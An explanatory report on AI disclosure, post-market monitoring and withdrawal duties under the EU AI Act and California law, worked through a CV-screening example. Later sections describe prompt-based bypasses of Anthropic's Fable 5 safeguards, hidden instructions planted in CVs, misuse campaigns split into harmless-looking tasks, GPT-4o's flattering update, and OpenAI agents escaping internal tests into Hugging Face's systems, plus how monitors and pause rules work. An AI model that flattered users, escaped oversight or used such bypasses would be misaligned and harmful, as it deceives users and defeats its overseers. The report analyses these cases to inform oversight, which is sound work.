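Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required a notice telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Suppliers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a form that software can detect. The extra time for older systems ended on 2 December 2026, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explains, so the marking rule now covers both old and new systems.

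Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when using emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. According to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission has published guidelines on Article 50, and a voluntary code on marking content is available. Under the July amendments, the Commission must assess whether following such a code is enough to comply, and can impose common rules if it is not.

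If the CV tool writes rejection emails, the software company probably has to mark the text as AI-generated, although applicants would not see the mark. The employer does not have to label the emails, because they do not inform the public about anything.

The duty to tell job applicants that software ranked them is in Article 26(11) of the Act, which starts to apply in December 2027. Until then, applicants are entitled under Article 50 to know that the chatbot arranging their interview is a machine, but the Act does not entitle them to know that software ranked their CVs. Data protection law already requires employers to disclose certain fully automated decisions, though an employer may argue that this rule does not apply because a recruiter looked at the ranking before rejecting anyone.

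Even in 2027, the employer's notice to applicants can be short. It has to tell them that the employer is using a high-risk system on them, and one sentence in the job advertisement may be enough. Article 26(11) does not require the employer to explain the criteria or give the applicant's score. The notice still matters because Article 86 separately lets people ask for an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions, and applicants cannot ask about a system they don't know exists. The employer must notify existing staff earlier, before it starts using the tool.

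Anyone looking into hiring tools will also be able to use a public EU database, in which suppliers must register most high-risk systems. The Commission tried to drop registration for systems in sensitive areas that their suppliers consider not to be high-risk, such as a program that only converts CVs into a standard layout. Lewis Silkin reports that the attempt failed, although suppliers of such systems now have less information to enter. A private employer does not have to register its use of a tool, but a city council does, and it may not use a high-risk tool that the supplier has failed to register.

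### Published frameworks and reports in the United States

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish more than the EU Act does, but on a narrower subject. Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million must publish a safety framework on their websites. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* (2025), the framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, reduces that risk, protects unreleased models from theft, and responds to critical safety incidents. The developer must update the framework at least once a year.

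All frontier developers, including those with less revenue, must also publish a transparency report on each new model. The report gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe any involvement of outside evaluators. A developer can meet these requirements with its existing model card if the card contains the information.

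Under SB 53, a company that violates its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Critics have already alleged that OpenAI violated its framework. The penalty makes companies' commitments more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to keep them vague, because vague commitments are harder to violate. The law limits this by prescribing the topics a framework must cover, though companies still choose their own thresholds.

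These documents would barely help the employer with the CV tool. The news organisation CalMatters reports that the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers events such as an attack that kills more than 50 people or damage of more than $1 billion. It does not cover sexism or racism. New York's governor said the state's own law was based on SB 53, so that law is unlikely to help the employer either. Since January 2026, another California law, AB 2013, has required developers to disclose details of their training data. Those details are somewhat closer to what a software company needs, but the company would still have to test how the data affect scores.

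### What companies disclose

The Transparency Index is the most detailed evidence on what developers disclose. It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company reveals its model's training data or how many people use the model. For the 2025 edition, researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of these wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time, and the companies could then contest the results.

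Companies scored an average of about 41 out of 100 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest score ever on the Index, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall comes from a harder test. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, left only nine unchanged, and scored four companies for the first time. But some companies also became more secretive, and a few stopped disclosing facts they had published a year earlier. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

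The scores are lowest on training data and on what happens after release, while companies disclose their own rules far more readily.

| Subject | Average share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for companies that build on the model | 75% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% |
| Monitoring after release | 43% |
| Impact (who uses the model and in which products) | 29% |
| Usage data (how much people use it and for what) | 25% |
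| Properties of the training data | 15% |

Six of the 13 companies met none of the usage indicators, and none of the 13 gave detailed figures for how much people use its flagship model. A software company can therefore usually find out whether a developer permits hiring uses, but not how many other firms use the model for hiring.

The Index measures disclosure, so IBM's score of 95 does not show that its models are safer than others. The scores also cover models from the first half of 2025, before most of the new laws applied. Companies that signed the EU Code of Practice scored about 11 points more on average than those that did not, but the Code appeared too late to have caused the difference.

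Later evidence suggests some improvement among the leading companies. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 documents from 13 organisations. It found that the companies with the best practices had made significant progress in sharing usage information, but that others often lagged. The public now has more information about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, but still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are.

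Disclosure is worse for agents than for the models inside them. For the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, filling in 45 fields for each. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 safety fields across all the agents, or 56%. The share missing was highest for agents sold to businesses, at 66%. Twenty-five agents had no published internal safety results, and only four had safety documentation specific to the agent. Documentation of the underlying model is not enough, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and instructions.

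The researchers did not test the agents, so a field may be empty only because the company has not disclosed what it does. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four agents.

Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents had no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with AI. Business platforms generally left this to their customers. Article 50 has since made that harder in the EU, because it requires suppliers to design chatbots that give this notice. But a customer that builds an agent on a platform and offers it under its own name may itself be the supplier.

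### The case against fuller disclosure

Companies object first that disclosure gives away trade secrets. A developer may have spent years working out which data produce a good model, and a rival could use that knowledge without doing the work. Copyright lawsuits give developers another reason to say little about their data, and published risk assessments may help people sue them. IBM's example weakens the trade-secrets objection, because the company met every indicator on data, computing power and other inputs and still sells its models. But IBM said the model it reported on cost about $10 million. A company that has spent far more on a leading model has more to lose, and Wan and colleagues found that the developers thought to use the most computing power were also the most secretive about it.

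The trade-secret argument is much weaker for the information an employer needs. The software company can report that its tool scores applicants who trained abroad four points lower than equally qualified applicants who did not, without revealing anything about how to build a model. The company may not want to publish an embarrassing figure, but embarrassment does not make it a trade secret.

Disclosure can also help attackers. If the software company explained exactly how the CV tool detects hidden instructions in white text, some applicants would learn how to avoid detection. The supplier can instead tell employers that a weakness exists and what to watch for, and publish the specifics only after fixing it. More general descriptions carry less risk. Eight of the 13 developers in the Transparency Index disclose how they protect their models from theft. They include Anthropic and Google, which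 both cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

Disclosures can go unread or say too little to be useful. Someone who applies for 20 jobs may receive 20 notices and read none of them. But notices cost little, so they are worth sending even if only the few applicants who want to challenge a rejection read them. Technical documents can be too vague, and earlier editions of the Transparency Index gave credit for descriptions of a model's abilities as broad as "text generation". The index later required specifics, and regulators could do the same by requiring error rates for named groups instead of a general statement about fairness.

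The usual compromise is to disclose information confidentially to regulators. The EU's fuller model documentation goes only to authorities, and large developers in California must send the state regular assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use. California exempts incident reports from public records requests. From 2027, the state will publish an anonymised summary of them, but CalMatters notes that it will not identify the models involved. Partnership on AI argues that private disclosure alone cannot create the trust that public information does.

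Confidentiality makes sense for details such as defences against theft, because a regulator can check them and a rival or criminal could exploit them. It is of little help to an employer choosing between two CV-screening tools. The employer cannot read the AI Office's files, and because those files describe the model, they would not show how either tool scores a nurse who trained abroad. Each tool's supplier could give employers results for such applicants under a confidentiality agreement, which would let customers compare products while protecting the supplier's secrets from competitors.

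## Monitoring a running system to catch faults early

A supplier's claims to employers about its CV tool may be true in January but false by June, so someone has to keep checking the tool while it runs. EU law requires the supplier to do most of that checking, with some help from the employer, while the developer watches for a narrower set of dangers.

### What the tool records and who keeps the records

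*Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, support the supplier's post-market monitoring, and let the deployer follow how the system is running. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. Suppliers of other high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, have to work out what to log.

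A good log entry for the CV tool would contain the time, the vacancy, a reference to the CV, the score, the cut-off, the versions of the model and the instructions, and what the recruiter did next. Without the model version, nobody could tell whether an update caused a run of odd scores. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends logging each run of the model. Such a log lets the supplier find the inputs that trigger bad behaviour and notice gradual changes.

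The supplier and the employer must each keep the logs they control. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, suppliers must keep them for at least six months. The AI Act Service Desk gives the same minimum for deployers, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. If the software company hosts the tool, it probably controls nearly all the logs, and the employer may have only what it can export from a dashboard. An employer that wants its own evidence should therefore ask for the contract to include log exports.

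Six months is a short time in hiring. A nurse whom the tool rejected in January may hear in September that other nurses from the same college were rejected too, and by then both companies may have lawfully deleted the logs. The Act requires companies to keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", and six months is only the minimum. Some companies will not keep them even that long. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that these cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

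### Where the standards stand

Technical standards are supposed to turn these general duties into instructions engineers can follow. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing them at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, authorities presume that a supplier who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers.

By December 2026 one such standard, EN 18286, was in place. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first published in support of the Act. It covers the supplier's quality management system, which, under the European Commission's request, includes the process for post-market monitoring. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October.

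The standards on logging and human oversight are still drafts. Consultation on the logging standard ends on 20 August 2026 (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, 2026), and consultation on the human oversight standard ends on 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). ISO/IEC 24970, a separate international standard, supplies much of the technical content on logging. Smith explains in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) that the European standard builds on it and links it to the Act's requirements.

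CEN plans to publish its logging draft, *AI trustworthiness framework*, on 30 May 2027. The quality management standard took three months to get from adoption to the Official Journal. At that pace, suppliers of hiring tools would have an officially recognised logging standard about three months before their duties begin, which is little time to redesign a product. The timetable has also slipped before. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

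How the bodies work has also drawn criticism. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a 27 November request for the Commission to make the process more open.

The logging draft demands more than Article 12 in some useful ways. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs for an authority or the supplier to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A supplier could hardly do that without logging the model version. An expected change that fails to happen, such as a missed nightly update, also counts as an event. If a harm is irreversible, the supplier must keep logs until someone can identify and attribute it. A lost job is arguably irreversible, since the employer has hired somebody else, so this rule could extend log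 retention from six months to a year or more. CEN warns that the draft may still change.

### The supplier's monitoring plan

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the supplier to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on how its system performs for as long as the system is in use. The data must let the supplier judge whether the system still meets the requirements it met at launch, including those on accuracy and human oversight. Where relevant, the supplier must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. The effort should be proportionate to the risks.

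The supplier has to write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation. A plan for the CV tool might commit the software company to running the same 300 test CVs through the tool every week, comparing scores between groups of applicants every month, and reading every complaint from an employer within three days. The plan should also set in advance how large a change triggers an investigation, because a company under commercial pressure can explain away almost any change after seeing it.

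The Act originally required the Commission to set a binding template for these plans, but since July 2026 it has required only guidance that includes a template. This suits a market where a CV tool and a heart monitor need different plans, but it also lets a supplier choose measures that rarely reveal faults. Makers of medical devices and certain other regulated products can add the new elements to their existing monitoring plans.

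### How many CVs it takes to see a rare fault

Suppose the tool garbles one CV in every 10,000, a fault rare enough that testing before sale was likely to miss it. If a fault affects a share *p* of cases, the chance of at least one faulty case in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.0001, this chance reaches 95% at *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999, or about 30,000 CVs.

An employer that receives 2,000 CVs a month needs 15 months to reach 30,000. If it kept its logs for only six months, it would have deleted the earliest ones long before then. A supplier serving 500 such employers handles a million CVs a month and reaches 30,000 in about a day.

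One faulty case is rarely enough to reveal a fault, though. A recruiter who sees one garbled CV will blame the applicant's software, and it might take five cases before anybody suspects the tool. Staff also overlook most faulty cases, since a garbled CV gets a low score and drops to the bottom of the list. The table shows how the time needed to notice a fault grows.

| Goal, with a 95% chance of reaching it | CVs needed | One employer | Supplier with 500 employers |
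|---|---|---|---|
| The fault occurs at least once | 30,000 | 15 months | About a day |
| The fault occurs at least five times | 92,000 | Nearly 4 years | About 3 days |
| Someone notices a case, if staff notice 1 in 20 | 600,000 | 25 years | 18 days |

No single employer can realistically find this fault, but the supplier can if it sees the cases or hears about them. A supplier that hosts the tool has the CVs and the scores, but it may not know which scores are wrong, because that takes someone who knows the job. The employers know the job but have little reason to spend time on reports that mostly help other companies. The supplier can make reporting take almost no effort, for example with a button beside each score that sends the case to its engineers. Regulators of medical devices have pooled reports from hospitals for decades for much the same reason.

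The arithmetic holds only if faults are spread evenly, and they usually aren't. If the garbled files all come from one Portuguese jobs site, an employer in Porto may see ten in a week while most of the others see none. That employer could find the fault alone, but the supplier would learn of it quickly only if the employer reported it. Developers could also pool reports from suppliers, because several suppliers may build on the same faulty model. But the Act does not appear to require suppliers to pass reports on to developers, so the reports will often stop at the supplier.

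### The cost of false alerts

With a million CVs a month, the supplier needs software to pick out suspicious cases. If its monitor catches 90% of garbled CVs and wrongly flags 0.1% of sound ones, it will flag 90 of that month's 100 garbled CVs and about 1,000 of the 999,900 sound ones. Because sound CVs are so much more common than garbled ones, only about one alert in 12 is real, even though the monitor classifies about 99.9% of CVs correctly.

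At ten minutes per alert, the checks take about 180 hours a month, slightly more than one full-time job, or two hours for each real fault. This is still far better than checking at random, since checking 1,090 randomly chosen CVs a month would turn up a garbled one only about once every nine months.

If the supplier made the monitor stricter, so that it caught only 60% of garbled CVs but wrongly flagged just 0.01% of sound ones, it would raise 60 real alerts and 100 false ones, which would take 27 hours to check. The stricter setting is probably better for this kind of fault. Sixty cases are enough to show that a file format is causing trouble, and once the engineers know which format, they can search the logs for everyone it affected. For a rare but serious danger, such as someone seeking help with a weapon, one missed case may matter more than a thousand wasted checks.

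If 11 of every 12 alerts are false, staff may start closing them unread. The monitor then only creates a record that the company was warned. Even a leading developer can miss warnings, as OpenAI did in 2026. The plan should therefore limit alerts to a number that staff can check.

### Drift

Drift is a gradual change in a system's inputs or in the correct output for a given input. The inputs to a system that scores CVs change as more applicants use AI to write them. The correct score can change when a nursing qualification changes its syllabus, because the same line on a CV then means something different. In both cases no individual score looks wrong, so monitoring has to compare whole groups of scores.

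Suppose the number of applicants who score 70 or more falls as it did after the earlier model update, from 120 of 400 in March to 80 of 400 in April. If nothing had changed, a difference this large would arise by chance only about once in 1,000 times. The population stability index, a common measure from credit scoring, gives less warning. To calculate it, one multiplies the change in each score band's share of applicants by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old, then adds the results. With two bands, above and below 70, the index is about 0.05, and by convention anything under 0.1 counts as stable. A dashboard using that index would still show green even though a third fewer applicants would get interviews. Narrower bands would probably give a higher value, so the choice of measure in the monitoring plan matters a good deal.

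The supplier then has to find the cause, and its fixed set of 300 test CVs helps. If their scores have fallen too, the tool has changed. If they have stayed the same, the April applicants are different, perhaps because the employer advertised somewhere new.

A hiring tool's worst mistakes are also hard to detect, because employers find out how the people they hired perform but never learn how good the rejected applicants would have been. An employer can look for these mistakes by having a person read a random sample of rejected CVs without seeing the scores. If 5% of the tool's rejections are wrong, a sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one. Reading the sample takes a few hours, so an employer could do it every month.

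### Complaints from applicants

Applicants can notice faults that the recruiter cannot see. For example, a woman might get an interview only after resubmitting the same CV under a man's name, which is a better test than many companies run. Under Article 85 of the Act, anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the rules can complain to a market surveillance authority. However, the Act does not clearly require the supplier or the employer to run its own complaints channel for applicants.

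Complaints badly undercount faults, because most rejected job applicants assume that someone else was better qualified. The number of complaints also depends on how easy it is to complain and how many people know that software was involved, so it may rise simply because a newspaper published an article. Complaints are useful because their details can show the supplier what to test. For example, if five letters come from people who all took parental leave, the supplier can test how the software treats such applicants and find out how common the fault is.

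### What developers watch for

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice commit to monitoring their systemic-risk models after release. The chapter lists methods such as collecting user feedback, offering anonymous reporting channels, paying outsiders who find flaws, following public forums and code repositories, and analysing usage logs while protecting privacy. Signatories also commit to giving enough independent evaluators free access to the model. For their most capable models, they must generally update their risk report to the AI Office at least every six months. The European Commission's report on responsibilities under the Code adds that the people who monitor risk must have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

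All this concerns systemic risks. For signatories, these are mainly loss of control over the model, large-scale manipulation, serious cyberattacks, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

Developers have monitored mainly for misuse. Typically, automated classifiers scan requests and answers, staff investigate flagged accounts, and the company closes those that break its rules. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since it began publishing threat reports in February 2024. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that one criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them.

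Checking single requests is not enough, because some misuse, like the employers' faults, is visible only across many requests. In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers split the work into small tasks that looked harmless and told the model that they worked for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work. In February 2026 the company accused three Chinese laboratories of copying its model's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That is under 700 exchanges per account, a number an ordinary business customer could easily reach.

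These reports cover only the misuse that developers caught and chose to disclose. Outsiders cannot calculate what share of misuse developers miss. More reported cases could mean more misuse or better detection.

The supplier of the CV tool can spot misuse more easily than the developer because it knows that every batch of CVs should belong to a vacancy. If an employer uploads 90 CVs with no vacancy attached, all from people with the same current employer, someone may be ranking staff for redundancy.

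### Records for agents

If the CV tool becomes an agent that orders background checks and books interviews, three companies will each hold part of the record of what happened. Suppose a candidate loses an interview because the checking service returned the file of someone with the same name. The supplier's log shows a request and an answer, the checking service's log shows one search among thousands, and the calendar shows a cancellation. Unless these entries share a reference number, anyone investigating the error has to guess which ones belong together.

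*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed three measures: identifiers that show that an agent is acting and which agent it is, real-time monitoring, and logs of the agent's activity. Like a number plate, an identifier could let a service that checks it report a fault to whoever runs the agent. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already attaches a cryptographic signature to its web requests so that websites can verify where they come from. Identifiers help only if the services an agent uses check for them, and an operator who wants to avoid blame can leave them off.

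Activity logs also need to cover the people who work with the agent. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for high-risk work shared by people and AI. Many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to do what, or from nobody exercising oversight. The paper proposes a minimum record of these interactions. For the lost interview, that record would show whether the recruiter had approved the cancellation, had failed to object, or had never seen it. The proposal is sensible, although a record of approvals can be used to shift blame onto a recruiter who had ten seconds to decide.

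### Overseers who approve by habit

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, a requirement that does not apply to hiring tools.

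The recruiter with 400 ranked CVs shows how difficult this is. Reading all of them at three minutes each would take 20 hours, and the employer bought the tool to avoid that work. So the recruiter reads the top 30, finds them good, and concludes that the ranking works. A recruiter who checks only the top 30 would never find a strong applicant ranked 350th.

Awareness of automation bias is probably a weak defence against it. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise how unevenly the Act splits this task between suppliers and deployers in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. Suppliers must make awareness possible, but over-reliance also comes from the overseer's working conditions, which the employer controls. A recruiter with a target of 200 decisions an hour will follow the system's ranking however good the training was.

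Checking whether oversight works is also hard. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts checklists, which take few resources but may be ineffective, with experiments on real overseers, which take many and depend on the setting. In IAPP's view, evidence that goes beyond an organisational chart would include a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority to decide, the events that trigger intervention, and a record of what happened when the system went wrong.

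An employer can test human review inexpensively by planting 20 invented CVs with obviously wrong scores and counting how many the recruiter corrects. It must keep the invented applicants out of the real decisions. If the recruiter corrects four, human review is catching about a fifth of such errors, and the employer should stop treating it as a safeguard. The share of scores that recruiters override is easier to collect but harder to interpret, since a rate near zero could mean an excellent tool or an inattentive recruiter.

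### What companies cannot see or may not keep

Privacy law conflicts with nearly all the measures above. CVs contain names, addresses, career histories and sometimes hints of illness or religion, and EU data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. A supplier could log only a reference number and a score, but then it could not rerun the affected CVs if it discovered a fault. Keeping the full text for a limited time, under tight access controls, is probably the better compromise for a tool that decides who gets an interview.

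The problem is more serious in checks for discrimination. To find out whether the tool marks down disabled applicants, the supplier needs to know who is disabled, and the law specially protects that information. The AI Act allows the use of such data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. Testing with pairs of invented CVs avoids the need for this data, but it reveals only the biases that someone thought to test for. Recruiters also have privacy rights, and logging how long each of them spends on each CV is a form of workplace surveillance.

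Some business customers forbid developers to keep their data. In 2025 OpenAI's default was to keep text sent through its programming interface for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but approved customers could choose to have none retained. This option appeals to the software company because it keeps applicants' CVs out of another firm's storage. The developer can still scan each request as it arrives, but it cannot go back over last month's requests when it learns of a new kind of attack, and it would struggle to spot a campaign that spreads harmless-looking tasks over several weeks. A developer could keep only the requests that its classifiers flag, which protects most customers' data but leaves no record of anything the classifiers missed.

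Developers of downloadable models can't scan requests, because the models run on other people's computers. If someone runs a copy at home for a cyberattack, the developer will hear of it only from victims, researchers or public forums. Identifiers don't solve this, because whoever runs the copy can remove them. Websites and other services that an agent contacts can still log what it does to them, so much of the monitoring of downloadable models will have to happen there.

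## Preventing further harm by fixing, suspending or withdrawing a system

Suppose the supplier's monthly check shows that, since the last model update, CVs that mention parental leave score nine points lower than otherwise identical CVs that don't. The supplier repeats the test and gets the same result, confirming a fault in a tool that 500 employers are using.

### From a confirmed fault to a cure

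The supplier should contain the fault without waiting to understand it fully. It can switch off the ranking within minutes and show recruiters the CVs in order of arrival. It then tells employers which dates and vacancies the fault affected, and fixes the tool, perhaps by going back to the older model. Before restoring the ranking, the supplier reruns its test CVs, because a repair can introduce a new fault. It can restore the ranking for a few employers first and watch the scores for a day or two.

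Repairing a CV-screening tool does not help the people it has already rejected. If the tool scores a million CVs a month, it scores about 700,000 during a fault that lasts three weeks. If the fault lowers the scores of CVs that mention parental leave, and 2% of them do, 14,000 people receive a score that is too low. Someone has to rescore their CVs and reopen the vacancies that are still unfilled.

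Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a supplier that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". The Act defines withdrawal as keeping a system from reaching new customers, and recall as getting it back from existing customers or disabling it. The supplier must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the supplier must investigate the causes and inform the market surveillance authority. Article 20 does not require the supplier to tell the applicants.

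Article 26(5) separately requires the employer to stop using a tool if it has reason to think the tool is dangerous, even without proof. The article gives no test for when the employer may start using the tool again. Both duties begin with the other hiring rules on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*.

Authorities can intervene if companies do not act. Under Article 79, a market surveillance authority that finds a risky system in breach of the Act must order the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. Unless the matter is urgent, the company gets at least ten working days to respond before the authority issues the order. If the company fails to act, the authority can ban or withdraw the system, and the company risks a fine. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that the developer of a general-purpose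 model restrict, withdraw or recall it.

### Who can stop what

| Party | If the model is hosted | If the supplier runs a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can change or switch off the model for everyone, or block one customer | Can publish a corrected version and stop offering the old one |
| Supplier | Can switch off a feature, restore old instructions or change models | Can do the same, and decides when to install a corrected version |
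| Deployer | Can stop using the tool | Can stop using the tool |

Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall every copy. In August 2024 the video-generation company Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from the hosting site Hugging Face. Other users had kept the files, and they were soon available again from a mirror on the same site. An authority can order a known supplier to stop using a faulty copy, but it cannot find every copy on private computers. Developers of downloadable models therefore have to do most of their safety work before release.

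Stopping a hosted model does not undo what it has done. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for companies that build on its models, describes a system that reviews agents' reasoning and actions and can block a conversation. The review runs alongside the agent, so the agent may complete an action before the system flags it. If the CV tool were an agent sending rejection emails, it might have sent 30 before the block. The guide tells the company to stop further actions, keep the records and have a person review any changes the agent made. Automatic blocking also depends on how the company connects to the model. The system does not cover one of OpenAI's main interfaces, so a supplier needs its own way to stop the agent.

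### Rules for when to stop

In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. By the company's account, its tests before launch had looked good. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update on 25 April. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI later said it would let concerns like the testers' block a launch even without a measurement to support them.

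After its agents escaped from internal tests in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI adopted a stricter rule for severe alerts in its own research. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated detectors that check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

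The rule makes stopping the default when staff are unsure. Without it, a team that has spent weeks on a training run has a strong incentive to let the run continue while it investigates. But OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging a concern, so an agent could keep going for about an hour in total, which is a long time for software that can try thousands of actions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives fully autonomous shutdown as the eventual goal for severe cases.

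The monitoring covers training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and all tool use by the stronger Astra models. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. OpenAI also set the rule itself, and outsiders cannot directly check whether staff follow it when a pause would be expensive.

OpenAI restarted work in stages. It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also reviewed its research workloads one at a time and prioritized safety work when moving them to more secure environments. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the large training run the company had held back longest resumed on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

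### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards with prompts, and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports that a US company took concerns about such a bypass to senior officials.

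At 5:21pm Washington time, three days after the release, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. It could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A script run by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), which sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, got its last reply just before 9:58pm and an error at 9:59pm, less than five hours after the order arrived.

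*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story published by Dawn, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, and that its published opinions had held remote use of software was not an export.

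In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow, that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases of leading models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, replied that Fable was Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails failed, Mythos's hacking abilities would fall into the wrong hands. *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* (Willing, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying that Anthropic had to patch any vulnerability, "big or small".

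Customers had no warning. Open Fable conversations ended in an error, and new ones switched to another Claude model, as Asma reported in *Anthropic shuts down its newest AI models after surprise government action*. Companies that had built Fable into their own software had to change their code. One of them, the legal-technology firm Legion, sued the government on 23 June. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion, which has Canadian developers in Canada, called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". Legion made that claim as a litigant. Fable had been on sale for only three days, and Anthropic's older models kept working. The same order against a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would have done far more damage.

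On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Customers using Fable through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited longer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the fix, a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The company also tested eight other models, and all of them, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

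If those tests are right, the shutdown prevented little, because an attacker could have used another model. Stopping first was still defensible, much as it is under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, because officials did not have the results on 12 June and a bypass that reveals one minor ability may reveal others. The procedure is harder to defend. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government did not publish the letter. A senior Commerce official later told Congress that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

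On 23 July two members of Congress introduced a bill that would create an explicit shutdown power. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to do so if a system could cause catastrophic harm.

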